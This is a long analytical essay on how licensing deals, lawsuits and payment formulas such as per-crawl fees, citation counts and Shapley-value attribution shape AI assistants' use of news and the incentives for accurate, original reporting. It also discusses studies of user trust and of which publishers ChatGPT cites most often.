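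Trust would matter less if people learned from experience which assistants to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed some assistants always to argue for the correct answer and others always to argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. When they didn't, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. The researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive without feedback.

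These puzzles were deliberately hard, and the participants in the first experiment were psychology students, so the percentages won't carry over to news. But someone who asks about the news usually gets no more feedback than the people who couldn't tell the assistants apart. A parent who reads that the water at a school is safe may never find out that the answer was wrong. Election results and football scores are among the exceptions, because the truth is public within hours and a wrong answer is embarrassing. This may be partly why AI companies buy vote counts from AP, and it suggests that they have the least reason to be careful with local and investigative stories, which few other outlets can confirm.

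Publishers' own research presents their value more favourably. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 1,000 people in the UK and published the findings in July 2026. In the association's article *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, Reeves (2026) reports that more than 90% trusted an AI answer if it cited a source they trusted completely, compared with about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted and about 10% for one they completely distrusted.

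AOP's members sell what this survey found valuable. The result is also a correlation. Someone who trusts the BBC completely may be more trusting in general, and might have found the answer just as believable without the BBC's name. The survey does not necessarily contradict Yang. People may well judge an answer by its source when a pollster points the source out, but hardly look at it when choosing between two answers on a screen.

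If AOP is right, its finding gives AI companies a good reason to license well-known news brands and a weaker one to report them faithfully. In its summary (2026) of *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, AOP warns that people are more likely to accept an answer without clicking through when they trust its source, which lowers d in the calculation above. A well-known newspaper's name would then make an error more persuasive and harder to catch, though the damage might be greater if the error came out.

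*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only 26% of ChatGPT users in the same survey said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. People may overstate their willingness to click, and opening an article isn't the same as comparing it with the answer. Suppose that 26% of readers open one of three cited pages, that only one of those pages would expose the error, and that one in ten people who open that page notice the error. Fewer than 1% of readers would then notice it, which is close to the illustrative value of d.

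The true figure could be higher for serious subjects. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many respondents said they verify AI answers, especially on health or politics. Simon and Nielsen name the project's core funder as the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the company that owns the Reuters news agency. This survey therefore also has a link to the news business, though a looser one than AOP's. It too relies on people's own accounts of what they do.

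### Suing over invented articles

Courts could raise L even if users never did. Most publishers' lawsuits against AI companies are mainly about copyright, which does little directly to improve accuracy. Copyright restricts copying, and inventing a New York Times article doesn't involve copying one. A company worried about copyright might even have its assistant paraphrase more, which leaves more room for mistakes.

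American trademark law addresses the problem more directly. A publisher can sue for *false designation of origin* if someone uses its name in a way likely to mislead people about who produced or approved something. The owner of a famous name can also sue for *dilution* by arguing that bad associations damage the name. *Journalistic Implications of AI*, a law review article, explains how the newspapers applied dilution to ChatGPT, arguing that false claims attributed to them make their reporting look poor.

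Legal claims over false attributions could strongly affect an AI company's decision. If the company expects a 10% chance of having to pay $10 million over a million noticed false attributions, the expected cost of each one rises by $1, as much as the contractual penalty that made checking worthwhile. A publisher can bring such a claim without a licensing deal.

The best-known case, the Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, no longer includes a trademark dilution claim. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) initially let the Times and the Daily News newspapers pursue dilution claims, finding that the newspapers had plausibly alleged that their names were famous. The newspapers later dropped these claims. In August 2026 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed them with prejudice, so the papers can't bring them again, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge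 Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* presents that month's orders as evidence that the claims don't hold up under scrutiny, but the court dismissed the dilution claims because the newspapers had withdrawn them, and it did not decide whether invented articles dilute a newspaper's name.

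In September both sides asked Judge Stein to decide central questions in the case without a trial, including questions about copyright and a related claim about the removal of copyright notices. PPC Land reported at the time that the court had set no date for argument. Whoever wins, AI companies are unlikely to learn from the ruling what a false attribution will cost them.

As far as public records show, the trademark claims against Perplexity are still pending and the court has not ruled on the claims themselves. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post accuse Perplexity of making up text and attributing it to their publications, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb in *Dow Jones and Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025). In August 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the suit or move it to another court. The two sides had until 19 October 2026 to finish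 exchanging expert evidence, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026).

The New York Times filed its own suit against Perplexity in December 2025. It objects to invented content shown beside its trademarks, and to versions of its articles that omit passages without saying so. The second complaint is more ambitious, because an answer can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. In April, Perplexity (2026) asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports that Perplexity has also suggested that merely citing a source does not imply affiliation with it. That defence is reasonable for an accurate citation but weaker for an invented article. The Times opposed the motion in May, and Law360's *The New York Times Company v.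 Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) shows no decision in the latest activity it lists.

Publishers have done best so far against Cohere, a company that builds AI models for businesses. In November 2025 a court refused to dismiss their claims of trademark infringement and false designation of origin over Cohere's display of their names with invented articles, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). The court found the publishers' theory plausible enough to proceed, but they still have to prove it. No AI company has yet had to work out how much such an error would cost it.

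A dilution claim would not help the *Courier*, even if a publisher eventually won one, because dilution law protects only famous names. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, when the technology publisher Ziff Davis made a dilution claim against OpenAI, the court accepted that Mashable might be famous enough but found that the company had not shown this for CNET, PCMag or IGN. A county newspaper therefore has little chance. A claim for false designation of origin does not require fame, but the *Courier* would still have to find the errors and pay lawyers.

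Lawsuits can also raise d, because courts can order AI companies to hand over records that publishers would not otherwise see. OpenAI had to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the Times case. *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs* (Moreno, 2026) reports that a judge ordered Perplexity to turn over seven more months of user logs in the Dow Jones case. But the judge refused the publishers' request for documents on how Perplexity measures and improves its product's performance, which might have shown what the company knew about its mistakes, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The figures PPC Land quotes from the ChatGPT conversations are about copying, and OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions. The same records could presumably show how often ChatGPT invented or misreported articles, but the published figures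 don't cover that.

An AI company can avoid the trademark risk of false attribution by no longer naming the publisher, without making its answers more accurate. Readers then get the same mistakes with no source to check them against. A licensing deal that requires credit prevents this, so trademark law might do more for accuracy when combined with such a deal.

Deals can also remove the threat of a lawsuit. A publisher that settles by signing a contract, as Folha did with OpenAI, presumably gives up its existing claims. Confidential terms determine whether it also gives up claims over articles the assistant invents in future. If it does, and the contract has no penalty for errors, the AI company has less reason to check that publisher's stories than it had before the deal.

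## How do different payment formulas reward original reporting?

Unlike a flat fee, usage-based payment depends on something the AI company can count. The choice of what to count affects how much money goes to the newspaper that did the reporting and how much to the sites that copied it.

Suppose the *Millbrook Courier*'s story about lead in school water reaches an assistant in two versions, the original and Yahoo's syndicated copy. A crawler fetches each version five times. The assistant then uses the story in 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 cite the *Courier* and 9,000 cite Yahoo. If the AI company pays one cent for each thing it counts, the two publishers receive these amounts:

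| What the AI company pays for | *Courier* | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Each fetch by a crawler | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Each citation | $10 | $90 |
| Each answer, split equally between the outlets that carried the story | $50 | $50 |
| Each answer, with everything going to the outlet that published first | $100 | $0 |

In practice, a price per fetch would have to be much higher than a cent, because one fetch can supply thousands of answers. Yahoo might also owe the *Courier* a share of its income under their syndication agreement. But the last three rows use the same price and the same 10,000 answers, and the *Courier*'s income still ranges from $10 to $100.

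### Flat fees and payment per crawl

Flat fees mostly reflect bargaining power. OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to an interviewee quoted by the Reuters Institute. Once a publisher has signed, the AI company pays it nothing extra for another investigation or for more cheaply produced articles. The publisher could cut its newsroom and collect the same fee until the contract comes up for renewal.

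Payment per crawl lets a small publisher charge without negotiating. The website sets a price, and a crawler must pay it to access the content. TollBit, one of the first companies to offer this, says more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology (Pachal, 2026, *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*). Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, launched its own version, Pay Per Crawl, in 2025.

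A publisher has to name its price before anyone knows how useful the page will be. Similarly, the buyer can't judge information without reading it, and after reading it, no longer needs to buy it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

The number of fetches is also a poor measure of value. *Making AI search smarter* (Conroy), Cloudflare's own account of the scheme, calls crawling "a crude measure of value" because a crawler might fetch one page once and use it in thousands of answers, but fetch another repeatedly and use it in none. Cloudflare's data suggest that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. A publisher paid per fetch could split one investigation across six pages, or keep making trivial edits to bring the crawler back. An AI company could pay once, store the page and use it for months.

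In July 2026 Cloudflare began turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, with two AI search companies as its first partners. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results, and You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content as needed. Publishers in the Ceramic programme also learn which queries led to their pages, which snippet appeared and how high it ranked, which is much more than most licensed publishers seem to learn. They can therefore see which questions bring in money, and could respond with useful follow-up reporting or with many nearly identical pages on the same topic.

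ChatGPT cites only a small share of the pages it retrieves, so a page that appears in search results may still not appear in an answer.

### Payment per citation

A citation is easier to check than a fetch, since anyone who sees the answer can see the link. But a page can influence an answer without being cited in it. Pachal points to a study of 1.4 million prompts in which Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, found that ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit for background on topics but rarely cited it. Under payment per citation, Reddit would earn very little for that use.

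The formula also gives the AI company a reason to cite less or to prefer Yahoo's free copy to the *Courier*'s original. A penalty for errors also gives it a reason to prefer the free copy.

Payment per citation rewards publishers for pages that assistants find easy to cite. A rewrite that answers the parent's question in its first sentence may earn more than the original investigation, which might open with a scene in a school kitchen. Drawing on earlier research, *MAXSHAPLEY* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) describes citations in AI search as highly unreliable and easily manipulated. Paying per citation would make manipulating them more profitable.

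Brokers also limit the price by crawling the web and selling AI companies access to the pages they collect. One of them, Exa, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. An AI company that can get a page for a tenth of a cent has little commercial reason to pay the *Courier* ten times as much. Jonathan Roberts of People Inc. complained to Pachal that the brokers "take content from the internet for free and sell it for money".

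### Payment by contribution

Several newer schemes are meant to pay publishers for what their articles add to an answer. Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Its first partners included AP, Condé Nast, Vox Media and the USA TODAY Company. Microsoft said the marketplace would pay publishers for "delivered value" and report how AI products use their content, but it did not specify in the announcement how it would calculate that value. An AP executive told the trade publication Digiday that the marketplace was "still experimental". Microsoft has also begun to bring in partners such as Yahoo, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream*.

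ProRata, an AI company, uses software to estimate how much each source contributed to a finished answer, then divides the payment accordingly. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, has agreed a deal with ProRata for its members and another with the AI company Bria. Digiday reports that payment under the Bria deal depends on how often a publisher's content is used in AI responses.

The Internet Licensing Collective, a nonprofit led by publishers, launched in November 2026 with Yahoo as its first licensee. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays publishers through the collective for content that its AI answer tool, Yahoo Scout, uses in responses. A single licence covers more than 3,000 media brands, according to *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026), so the *Courier* could in principle join without negotiating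 directly with Yahoo.

Under the collective's formula, payment depends on how an AI product uses the content and whether it credits the publisher. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example from Digiday's report, in which a publisher might receive less for an article an assistant uses to check a fact than AP would for detailed election results the assistant displays with credit. This rewards attribution, but it's an odd way to encourage accuracy, since checking a claim against a second newspaper is one of the most useful things an assistant can do with journalism.

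If Yahoo Scout answers from Yahoo's own copy of the *Courier*'s story, the *Courier* will benefit only if the collective traces the copy back to it.

It is also unclear how much money the collective will have available to distribute. The consultancy Mather Economics estimates that the market for collective licences is worth 15 to 35% of AI companies' revenue, 久遠 reports. That looks very optimistic, because the market's newest collective has only just found its first customer. Digiday reports that the RSL Collective, another nonprofit, also planned to charge a percentage of revenue, with some minimum thresholds, and had hired an economist to work out the details.

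Patel and colleagues object that existing compensation schemes have opaque rules and that no clear evidence shows payment follows a source's relevance to the answer. The most detailed public proposal for tying payment to relevance is *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, an October 2026 working paper by Markus Mobius and 14 co-authors. Eight of the 15 work at Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in the subject, but the paper presents the method as a proposal, not as the rule Microsoft's marketplace uses.

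### Splitting articles into facts and comments

Mobius and colleagues pay for *blocks*, which are single facts or comments. When a crawler finds a new article, a language model splits it into these short statements. A news block describes something that happened, such as "tests found too much lead at 14 Millbrook schools". A commentary block contains a reaction, an opinion or context, such as a parent's accusation that the county hid the results. The model attaches each comment to the fact it concerns.

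The system then compares blocks from different publishers and merges those that mean the same thing. For comments, it also has to compare the attached facts, because "This decision was a mistake" could refer to many different decisions. This produces a shared index with one row per block, listing every publisher that carried it and when each published it.

When someone asks a question, a search engine picks relevant articles as usual. The assistant's model then reads the blocks from those articles instead of the full text and marks the ones it uses in its answer. The system looks up those blocks in the index to divide the payment, so a publisher can earn money from an answer even if the search didn't return its article. Publishers could also inspect their rows and dispute mistakes, which would be much harder if payment depended on a language model's internal workings.

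The model reads each shared block only once, so it processed about half as much text in the researchers' test. This might also make answers more accurate, because Metales and colleagues found that models are more likely to treat a false claim as true when given several reprints of it. But the researchers' test did not measure accuracy, and they claim only that answers become cheaper.

### Three ways to split the credit

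Suppose an answer uses n blocks and there is one unit of money to divide. The paper compares three rules.

The *equal* rule gives every block the same value and splits it evenly among all the publishers that carried the block. If k is the number of publishers that carried a given block, then:

publisher's share = (1/n) × the sum of 1/k over the cited blocks it carried

The *provenance* rule gives a block's whole value to the publisher that carried it first. If several tie for first place, they split it, so with t as the number of publishers in the tie:

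publisher's share = (1/n) × the sum of 1/t over the cited blocks it was first to carry

The *completer* rule pays for being indispensable. Let v(S) be 1 if the publishers in a group S carried every cited block between them, and 0 if anything is missing. Now let publishers join the group one at a time in random order, and let S be those that joined before publisher p. Then:

p's share = the average of v(S with p) − v(S) over all possible orders

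In other words, a publisher's share is the probability that it is the one that completes the answer.

Suppose an AI answer contains one fact and one comment. Publisher A reported the fact first, and B and C repeated it. Only B published the comment.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Provenance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Completer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each block is worth 1/2. The equal rule splits the fact's 1/2 among A, B and C, so each gets 1/6. B also gets 1/2 for its comment, which therefore earns three times as much as A's scoop. The provenance rule gives A the whole 1/2 for the fact. Under the completer rule, A earns nothing for its discovery and B takes everything, because B carried both blocks and no group is complete without it.

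The three rules can be described with one model, in which a reader goes through the publishers' articles one after another and learns only from blocks she hasn't seen before. Her satisfaction after seeing a fraction x of the answer's blocks is x to the power α, and each publisher earns the satisfaction its articles add. If α is 1 and she reads in random order, the payments follow the equal rule. If she reads in order of publication instead, they follow the provenance rule. If the order is random and α becomes very large, an incomplete answer is worth almost nothing to her, and the payments approach the completer rule.

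Values in between give intermediate results. With α equal to 2 and a random order, half the blocks give the reader only a quarter of the satisfaction. In the example, A earns that quarter when the reader sees it first, which happens a third of the time, so A gets 1/12. C also gets 1/12, and B gets the remaining 5/6. A marketplace could also pay halfway between the equal and provenance amounts, which would give A 1/3, B 7/12 and C 1/12.

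All three rules are examples of the *Shapley value*, a standard method in game theory for dividing what a group produces. It pays each member the average amount that the member adds when the group assembles in random order. The payments always add up to the total, and a member who never adds anything gets nothing. The rules differ in what they count as adding something, which the method leaves open. The provenance rule requires assuming that a copy is worth nothing even when the original is unavailable. The paper acknowledges that this is literally false, since Yahoo's copy is very useful to the parent if the *Courier*'s website is down.

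### The test on 1,974 queries

The researchers tested the rules on 1,994 queries about the war between Iran and the United States, all entered into a major search engine within one hour on 28 June 2026. Of these, 1,974 produced an answer that cited at least one block. The index covered 1,375 publishers.

On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each cited fact or comment. The average was 35.1 for facts and 5.6 for comments. Before calculating any payments, the researchers labelled 137 publishers as premium, meaning established outlets with large newsgathering operations. Most of these were national newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters.

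| Result | Equal | Provenance | Completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium publishers' share of all payments | 41.9% | 46.3–49.6% | 49.6% |
| Their share of payments for facts | 38.0% | 48.5% | 42.2% |
| Their share of payments for comments | 47.7% | 52.0% | 51.1% |
| Share going to the 50 best-paid publishers | 50.1% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Contributing publishers that get nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |

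The range for provenance comes from four ways of handling missing publication times. The other provenance figures use the times as the crawler stored them.

The choice between the equal and provenance rules changes premium publishers' combined share by about four to eight percentage points, or $4–8 million of a $100 million pool. That would pay for many reporters but wouldn't transform the economics of news. The choice can matter much more to an individual publisher. One premium outlet's share rose from 0.62% under the equal rule to 4.70% under provenance, apparently because many others had repeated facts it published first.

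The equal rule gives publishers a reason to favour opinion over original reporting. If 35 outlets carry a fact, the one that discovered it gets less than 3% of the fact's value, while an outlet with an exclusive comment keeps all of the comment's value. More outlets repeat an important discovery, so the discoverer gets a smaller share of its value. A newsroom that wanted to maximise this income might move reporters to opinion columns.

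An owner can also easily raise its share under the equal rule by republishing a fact on several sites, because the index identifies publishers by their web domains. In the worked example, if C's owner republished the fact on two more sites, its total share would rise from 1/6 to 3/10 and A's would fall from 1/6 to 1/10. The index ignores extra copies on the same site, but it would have to identify sites with the same owner to prevent this.

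Provenance removes the reward for copying, but it pays nothing to more than a third of the publishers that contributed, so they would have little reason to join. It raised American premium outlets' share from 20.1% to 28.7% but slightly lowered that of premium outlets elsewhere, from 21.8% to 20.9%. The researchers warn against reading too much into a single news event and note that the articles came from a search product aimed at the United States.

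The completer rule rewards material that no other publisher has, which includes exclusive reporting but also odd phrasing. If the software fails to recognise that two sentences state the same fact, a publisher can look indispensable by accident, or deliberately by writing in a way that is hard to match. The researchers therefore treat this rule as an extreme case and don't recommend it.

War coverage is also unusually repetitive. Far fewer than 35 outlets would carry the *Courier*'s story about school water, so the rules might produce more similar results for local news. The index also covers only pages that the crawler reached. If the *Courier* blocked the crawler, Yahoo's copy would appear to be the first version, and Yahoo could get the credit.

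### Why the rules look alike within one search

The differences between the rules almost disappear if the system compares only the articles returned by a search for one question. In the test, each search returned about 12 pages. Within those pages, each cited block had an average of 1.23 publishers, and 86.2% of the blocks had only one. Most facts therefore looked exclusive, so it made little difference whether the rule paid every publisher that had a fact, the first to have it or whichever was indispensable. Premium publishers received about 54% under each rule.

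In the worked example, suppose the search returns only B's article. All three rules then pay B everything, because B is the only known source of both the fact and the comment. Nothing in the retrieved material shows that A reported the fact first. Analyzing more carefully how the model used B's article wouldn't help, because the missing information is in an article the system never retrieved.

A marketplace that promises to reward original reporting needs a record of what other publishers carried and when, even if its software is good at tracing answers to their sources. Large publishers may not push for such a record. Premium outlets together got 54% under the narrow comparison but at most 50% under any of the three rules with the shared index, presumably because the search engine already favoured them.

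### The trouble with timestamps

The provenance rule depends on knowing who published first, but web pages often lack an exact publication time. Of the 7,553 pages in the test, 966 had no publication time and another 3,043 listed exactly midnight, which usually means the page gave only a date. Of premium publishers' pages, 33.3% had an exact time, compared with 58.4% of the others.

A page that gives only a date is stored as published at midnight, so it ranks ahead of a page accurately timed at nine that morning. According to the paper, missing times count against premium publishers. But if most of their incomplete records are dates stored as midnight, the error should help them whenever the system uses the stored times. The results are consistent with this. Premium publishers' share under provenance was 49.6% with the stored times, 46.8% when articles from the same day were treated as ties,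 and 46.3% when only exact times were used. The lower figures are probably safer estimates of what provenance is worth to premium publishers.

One specialised information site ranked 95th under the equal rule and fourth under provenance, ahead of nearly every newsroom in the test. The researchers don't believe it broke the news and suspect that its recorded times simply placed it early in the order. If real payments depended on these times, publishers would have a strong reason to backdate their pages. An independent record of when a page first appeared would help, but a crawler can only record when it first fetched the page, which favours the sites it visits most often.

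Even perfect timestamps would show only who published first. Two newspapers may investigate the same story independently and publish an hour apart, while a third copies one of them within a minute. The index records this as one block with three publishers. Provenance therefore rewards speed, and it rewards original reporting only when the original reporter publishes first.

### None of the rules pays for truth

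The index records that a publisher made a claim, not whether the claim is true, and none of the paper's payment rules depends on truth. Paying for verified facts would require a separate way to verify them. The researchers argue that the lack of verification matters less than it might seem, because fabricated news is a tiny fraction of what people read.

That may be too lax for a system that pays for exclusives. Only one outlet publishes an invented fact, so if an assistant cites it, that outlet collects the fact's full value under both the equal and provenance rules. Under the equal rule, that is 35 times what each outlet earns for a true fact that 35 outlets carried. The completer rule pays the inventor even more, because an answer that includes the invention is incomplete without its inventor.

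Honest mistakes cause a similar problem. Suppose a rival hears about the lead tests and rushes out a story that says 41 schools failed, an hour before the *Courier* correctly reports 14. The two numbers form separate blocks. If the assistant uses the wrong one, the rival gets paid instead of the *Courier*. Provenance gives outlets more reason to rush, since the second outlet to report a fact earns nothing for it and nobody has to repay the money after a correction.

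Payment under these rules also doesn't depend on whether the answer matches its source. If the assistant marks the *Courier*'s block as a source but gets the number wrong, the *Courier* earns as much as it would from a correct answer.

### MaxShapley

Patel and colleagues propose a method that needs no shared index. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points and scores how well each retrieved source supports each point. The value of a group of sources is then

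value of group I = Σ wⱼ × (the highest score for point j among the sources in I)

where wⱼ is the weight of point j. MaxShapley calculates each source's Shapley value from these scores. Because only the best source counts for each point, it can do this exactly by sorting the scores, without testing every possible combination of sources.

Suppose the *Courier*'s long investigation scores 0.6 on the point about lead levels, and a clear rewrite on another site scores 0.9. Under MaxShapley, they split the first 0.6 equally and the rewrite gets the remaining 0.3, so the *Courier* ends up with 0.3 and the rewrite with 0.6. A clear copy can earn twice as much as the original because the method doesn't account for who did the reporting. If every source supported a point either fully or not at all, MaxShapley would give the same result as the equal rule applied to the retrieved articles, which in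 the worked example is again 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

MaxShapley avoids a flaw in a simpler method, which pays each source according to how much the answer's quality drops when that source is removed. When two newspapers support the same fact, removing either one barely lowers the quality, so the simpler method pays both almost nothing for that fact.

The tests mainly show that MaxShapley needs little computation. It used less than 6% of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed, and it agreed closely with people's judgements of which sources were relevant. These tests used standard question-answering datasets, not breaking news. The method also assumes that a language model can score support reliably, and publishers would learn to write for that model. Its designers say the scoring could include accuracy, but the system would then need a way to tell whether a source is right.

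### How publishers might respond

Publishers will change what they write once their payment depends on a formula. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which publishers keep rewriting their pages to get credit in an AI answer. Each publisher's payoff is its share of the credit minus a penalty that rises as the page moves away from what the publisher originally wanted to say. In the game, the assistant's answer combines the pages closest to the question with the assistant's own knowledge.

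If the page closest to the answer gets all the credit, publishers may never stop rewriting their pages. A small edit can move a publisher from no credit to all of it, and its rivals then respond with edits of their own. In simulations with five publishers, the rewriting almost never stopped under this formula. It stopped much more often when credit rose gradually with relevance. The researchers could guarantee that it would stop for only one such gradual formula, and only if the assistant used every publisher's page. A real search picks a few pages out of millions, so the guarantee does not apply.

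Stability isn't always good for users. Winner-takes-all payment usually produced more relevant answers and citations than the gradual formulas, but it left publishers worse off. It also produced the least relevant answers when the answer came entirely from publishers' pages. That case is probably the closest to breaking news, which the assistant's model can't have learned in training.

The model treats articles as points in an abstract space and measures only how close they are to a question. Its publishers can rewrite articles but can't investigate anything. The model suggests that payment per citation could lead to endless rewriting, especially when assistants cite only a few pages. Because a page can be relevant and false, the model can't show whether the rewritten pages would be less accurate.

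Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, considers a more drastic response, in which publishers close their sites to AI crawlers. Each publisher has a quality θ between 0 and 1. The AI search engine keeps a fraction e of each page's value by answering users without sending them to the site. A publisher that stays open earns r(1 − e)θ, where r is the income per unit of quality it would earn from full search traffic. A publisher that closes earns ωθ − κ, where ω is its income per unit of quality from subscriptions, licensing and direct readers, and κ is a fixed cost of leaving.

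Because κ is the same for everyone while the income from alternatives rises with quality, the best publishers leave first. Suppose r is 1, ω is 0.6, κ is 0.2, and the engine keeps 80% of a page's value. A publisher of quality 0.8 earns 0.16 if it stays and 0.28 if it leaves, so it leaves. A publisher of quality 0.3 stays because it would lose money by leaving. In this example, publishers with quality above 0.5 leave. If quality is spread evenly among publishers, the average quality of those that stay falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

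The publishers that stay have less money for new work, and under the model's assumptions they also shift towards content that goes out of date quickly, such as live data. Above a certain value of e, new material no longer replaces what expires, and the open web gradually disappears as a source. A single engine optimizing for the long run would keep e below this threshold. With many engines, each gets only part of the benefit of limiting e, so together they move closer and closer to the threshold. Engines that optimize only for the quality of today's answers can exceed it.

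These conclusions depend heavily on Peyronnet's assumptions that search traffic pays for journalism, that better publishers have better alternatives, and that leaving costs a county newspaper as much as a national one. A small newspaper with excellent reporting and few subscribers might have no good alternative and would stay open at a loss. The model also counts licensing income as a reward for closing, although some publishers license their work and keep their sites open.

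In the model, the effect of AI companies' payments depends heavily on which publishers receive them. In the example, if licensing deals for closed publishers raise ω from 0.6 to 0.7, the dividing line falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and more of the good publishers leave. If the engine instead pays open publishers for using their work, raising the share of their pages' value that they keep from 20% to 40%, none of them gains by leaving.

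## Are licensed publishers cited more often?

ChatGPT cites publishers that have deals with OpenAI more often than it cites other news publishers. It's much less clear that the deals are the reason. OpenAI has mostly signed well-known publishers, and ChatGPT would probably have cited many of them without a deal.

The pattern appeared as early as 1 November 2024, when a reporter for the journalism institute Poynter (2024) counted the first 100 links in ChatGPT's answers to a series of searches and found that only 32 led to sites without an OpenAI deal. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told the reporter to treat such anecdotes with caution, but added that a preference for partners should not be surprising.

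### The 48% premium

The largest count of citations so far is OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026). The two companies matched 129.3 million citations from seven AI products in June 2026 with 91 licensing deals covering 314 publisher domains. OtterlyAI sells services that help brands track and increase their citations in AI answers, and PressRanger sells services that help public relations teams pitch stories to journalists. The study ends with advice on which publishers to pitch.

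If ChatGPT cited a page from one of OpenAI's licensees at all, it cited that page 10.2 times on average, 48% more than the 6.9 times for a page from an unlicensed publisher. Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no such advantage on the products of the company they had signed with.

| Publishers with a deal with | Product that cited them | Citations per cited page, compared with unlicensed publishers |
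|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 48% more |
| OpenAI | All seven products combined | 46% more |
| OpenAI and no other AI company | ChatGPT | 112% more |
| OpenAI and no other AI company | The other products | 45% more |
| Google | AI Overviews | Slightly fewer |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | About the same |

The results for Microsoft's Copilot show why the 48% may not be an effect of licensing. Publishers that had signed with OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity received 61% to 85% more citations per page on Copilot than unlicensed publishers. Microsoft has no obvious reason to favour Amazon's licensees. OtterlyAI and PressRanger conclude that Copilot cites big publishers more, and these are also the publishers that get deals.

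Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, points out that the data cover a single month and that the companies have not explained how they selected comparable unlicensed publishers. The companies say they also compared each licensee with unlicensed publishers that had a similar total number of citations. That check has two weaknesses. If a deal brings a publisher more citations, the publisher will be matched with bigger ones that did equally well without a deal, which hides part of the effect. And when two publishers have the same total, the one with more citations per page just has fewer cited pages.

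### The same publishers on other assistants

It is more useful to compare the same publishers on ChatGPT and elsewhere. Those that signed only with OpenAI had a premium of 112% on ChatGPT and 45% on the other products. A contract with OpenAI gives Google or Perplexity no reason to cite them, so the 45% presumably reflects qualities these publishers already had, which may include being famous or answering common questions well.

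Suppose an unlicensed publisher's page gets 10 citations on each product. If licensees' other strengths help them as much on ChatGPT as elsewhere, a licensee's page should get 14.5 citations on ChatGPT without special treatment. It gets 21.2, about 46% more.

The division removes any advantage a publisher has equally on every product, but not advantages specific to ChatGPT. A licensing contract could be one such advantage, but there are other possibilities. ChatGPT's search might happen to suit these publishers, or it might cover fewer of their competitors. OpenAI may also have approached publishers whose articles already worked well in ChatGPT.

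The remaining 46% also comes entirely from the publishers that signed only with OpenAI. OpenAI's licensees as a whole had a premium of 48% on ChatGPT and 46% on all seven products combined. ChatGPT supplied 57.9% of these licensees' citations and 32.4% of unlicensed publishers' citations. Excluding it from the combined figure puts the licensees' premium on the other six products at roughly 50%, so they had no additional premium on ChatGPT. This calculation is rough because it weights the products by their number of citations. Still, it's hard to see why a contract with OpenAI would stop increasing a publisher's citations once the publisher also signed with Amazon. A few unusual publishers might dominate the OpenAI-only group.

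All these averages leave out pages that a product never cited. Suppose ChatGPT cites ten of the *Millbrook Courier*'s pages ten times each. After a deal, it also cites 40 more pages once each. The *Courier*'s total rises from 100 citations to 140, but its average per cited page falls from 10 to 2.8. A deal that led ChatGPT to cite more of a publisher's articles could therefore look harmful on this measure.

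OpenAI's licensees seem to differ most from unlicensed publishers in how many of their pages ChatGPT cites. If a page counts once for each product that cites it, the study's figures imply that ChatGPT accounted for about 61% of the licensees' cited pages, compared with 34% for unlicensed publishers. For every 100 citations they received on other products, OpenAI's licensees received about 138 on ChatGPT, and unlicensed publishers received 48. Deals may therefore increase citations by more than the per-page premium suggests. But many unlicensed publishers block OpenAI's crawlers, which would produce the same gap by leaving ChatGPT with fewer of their pages to cite. Dividing citations by all of a publisher's online pages, cited or not, would at least show the full size of the difference.

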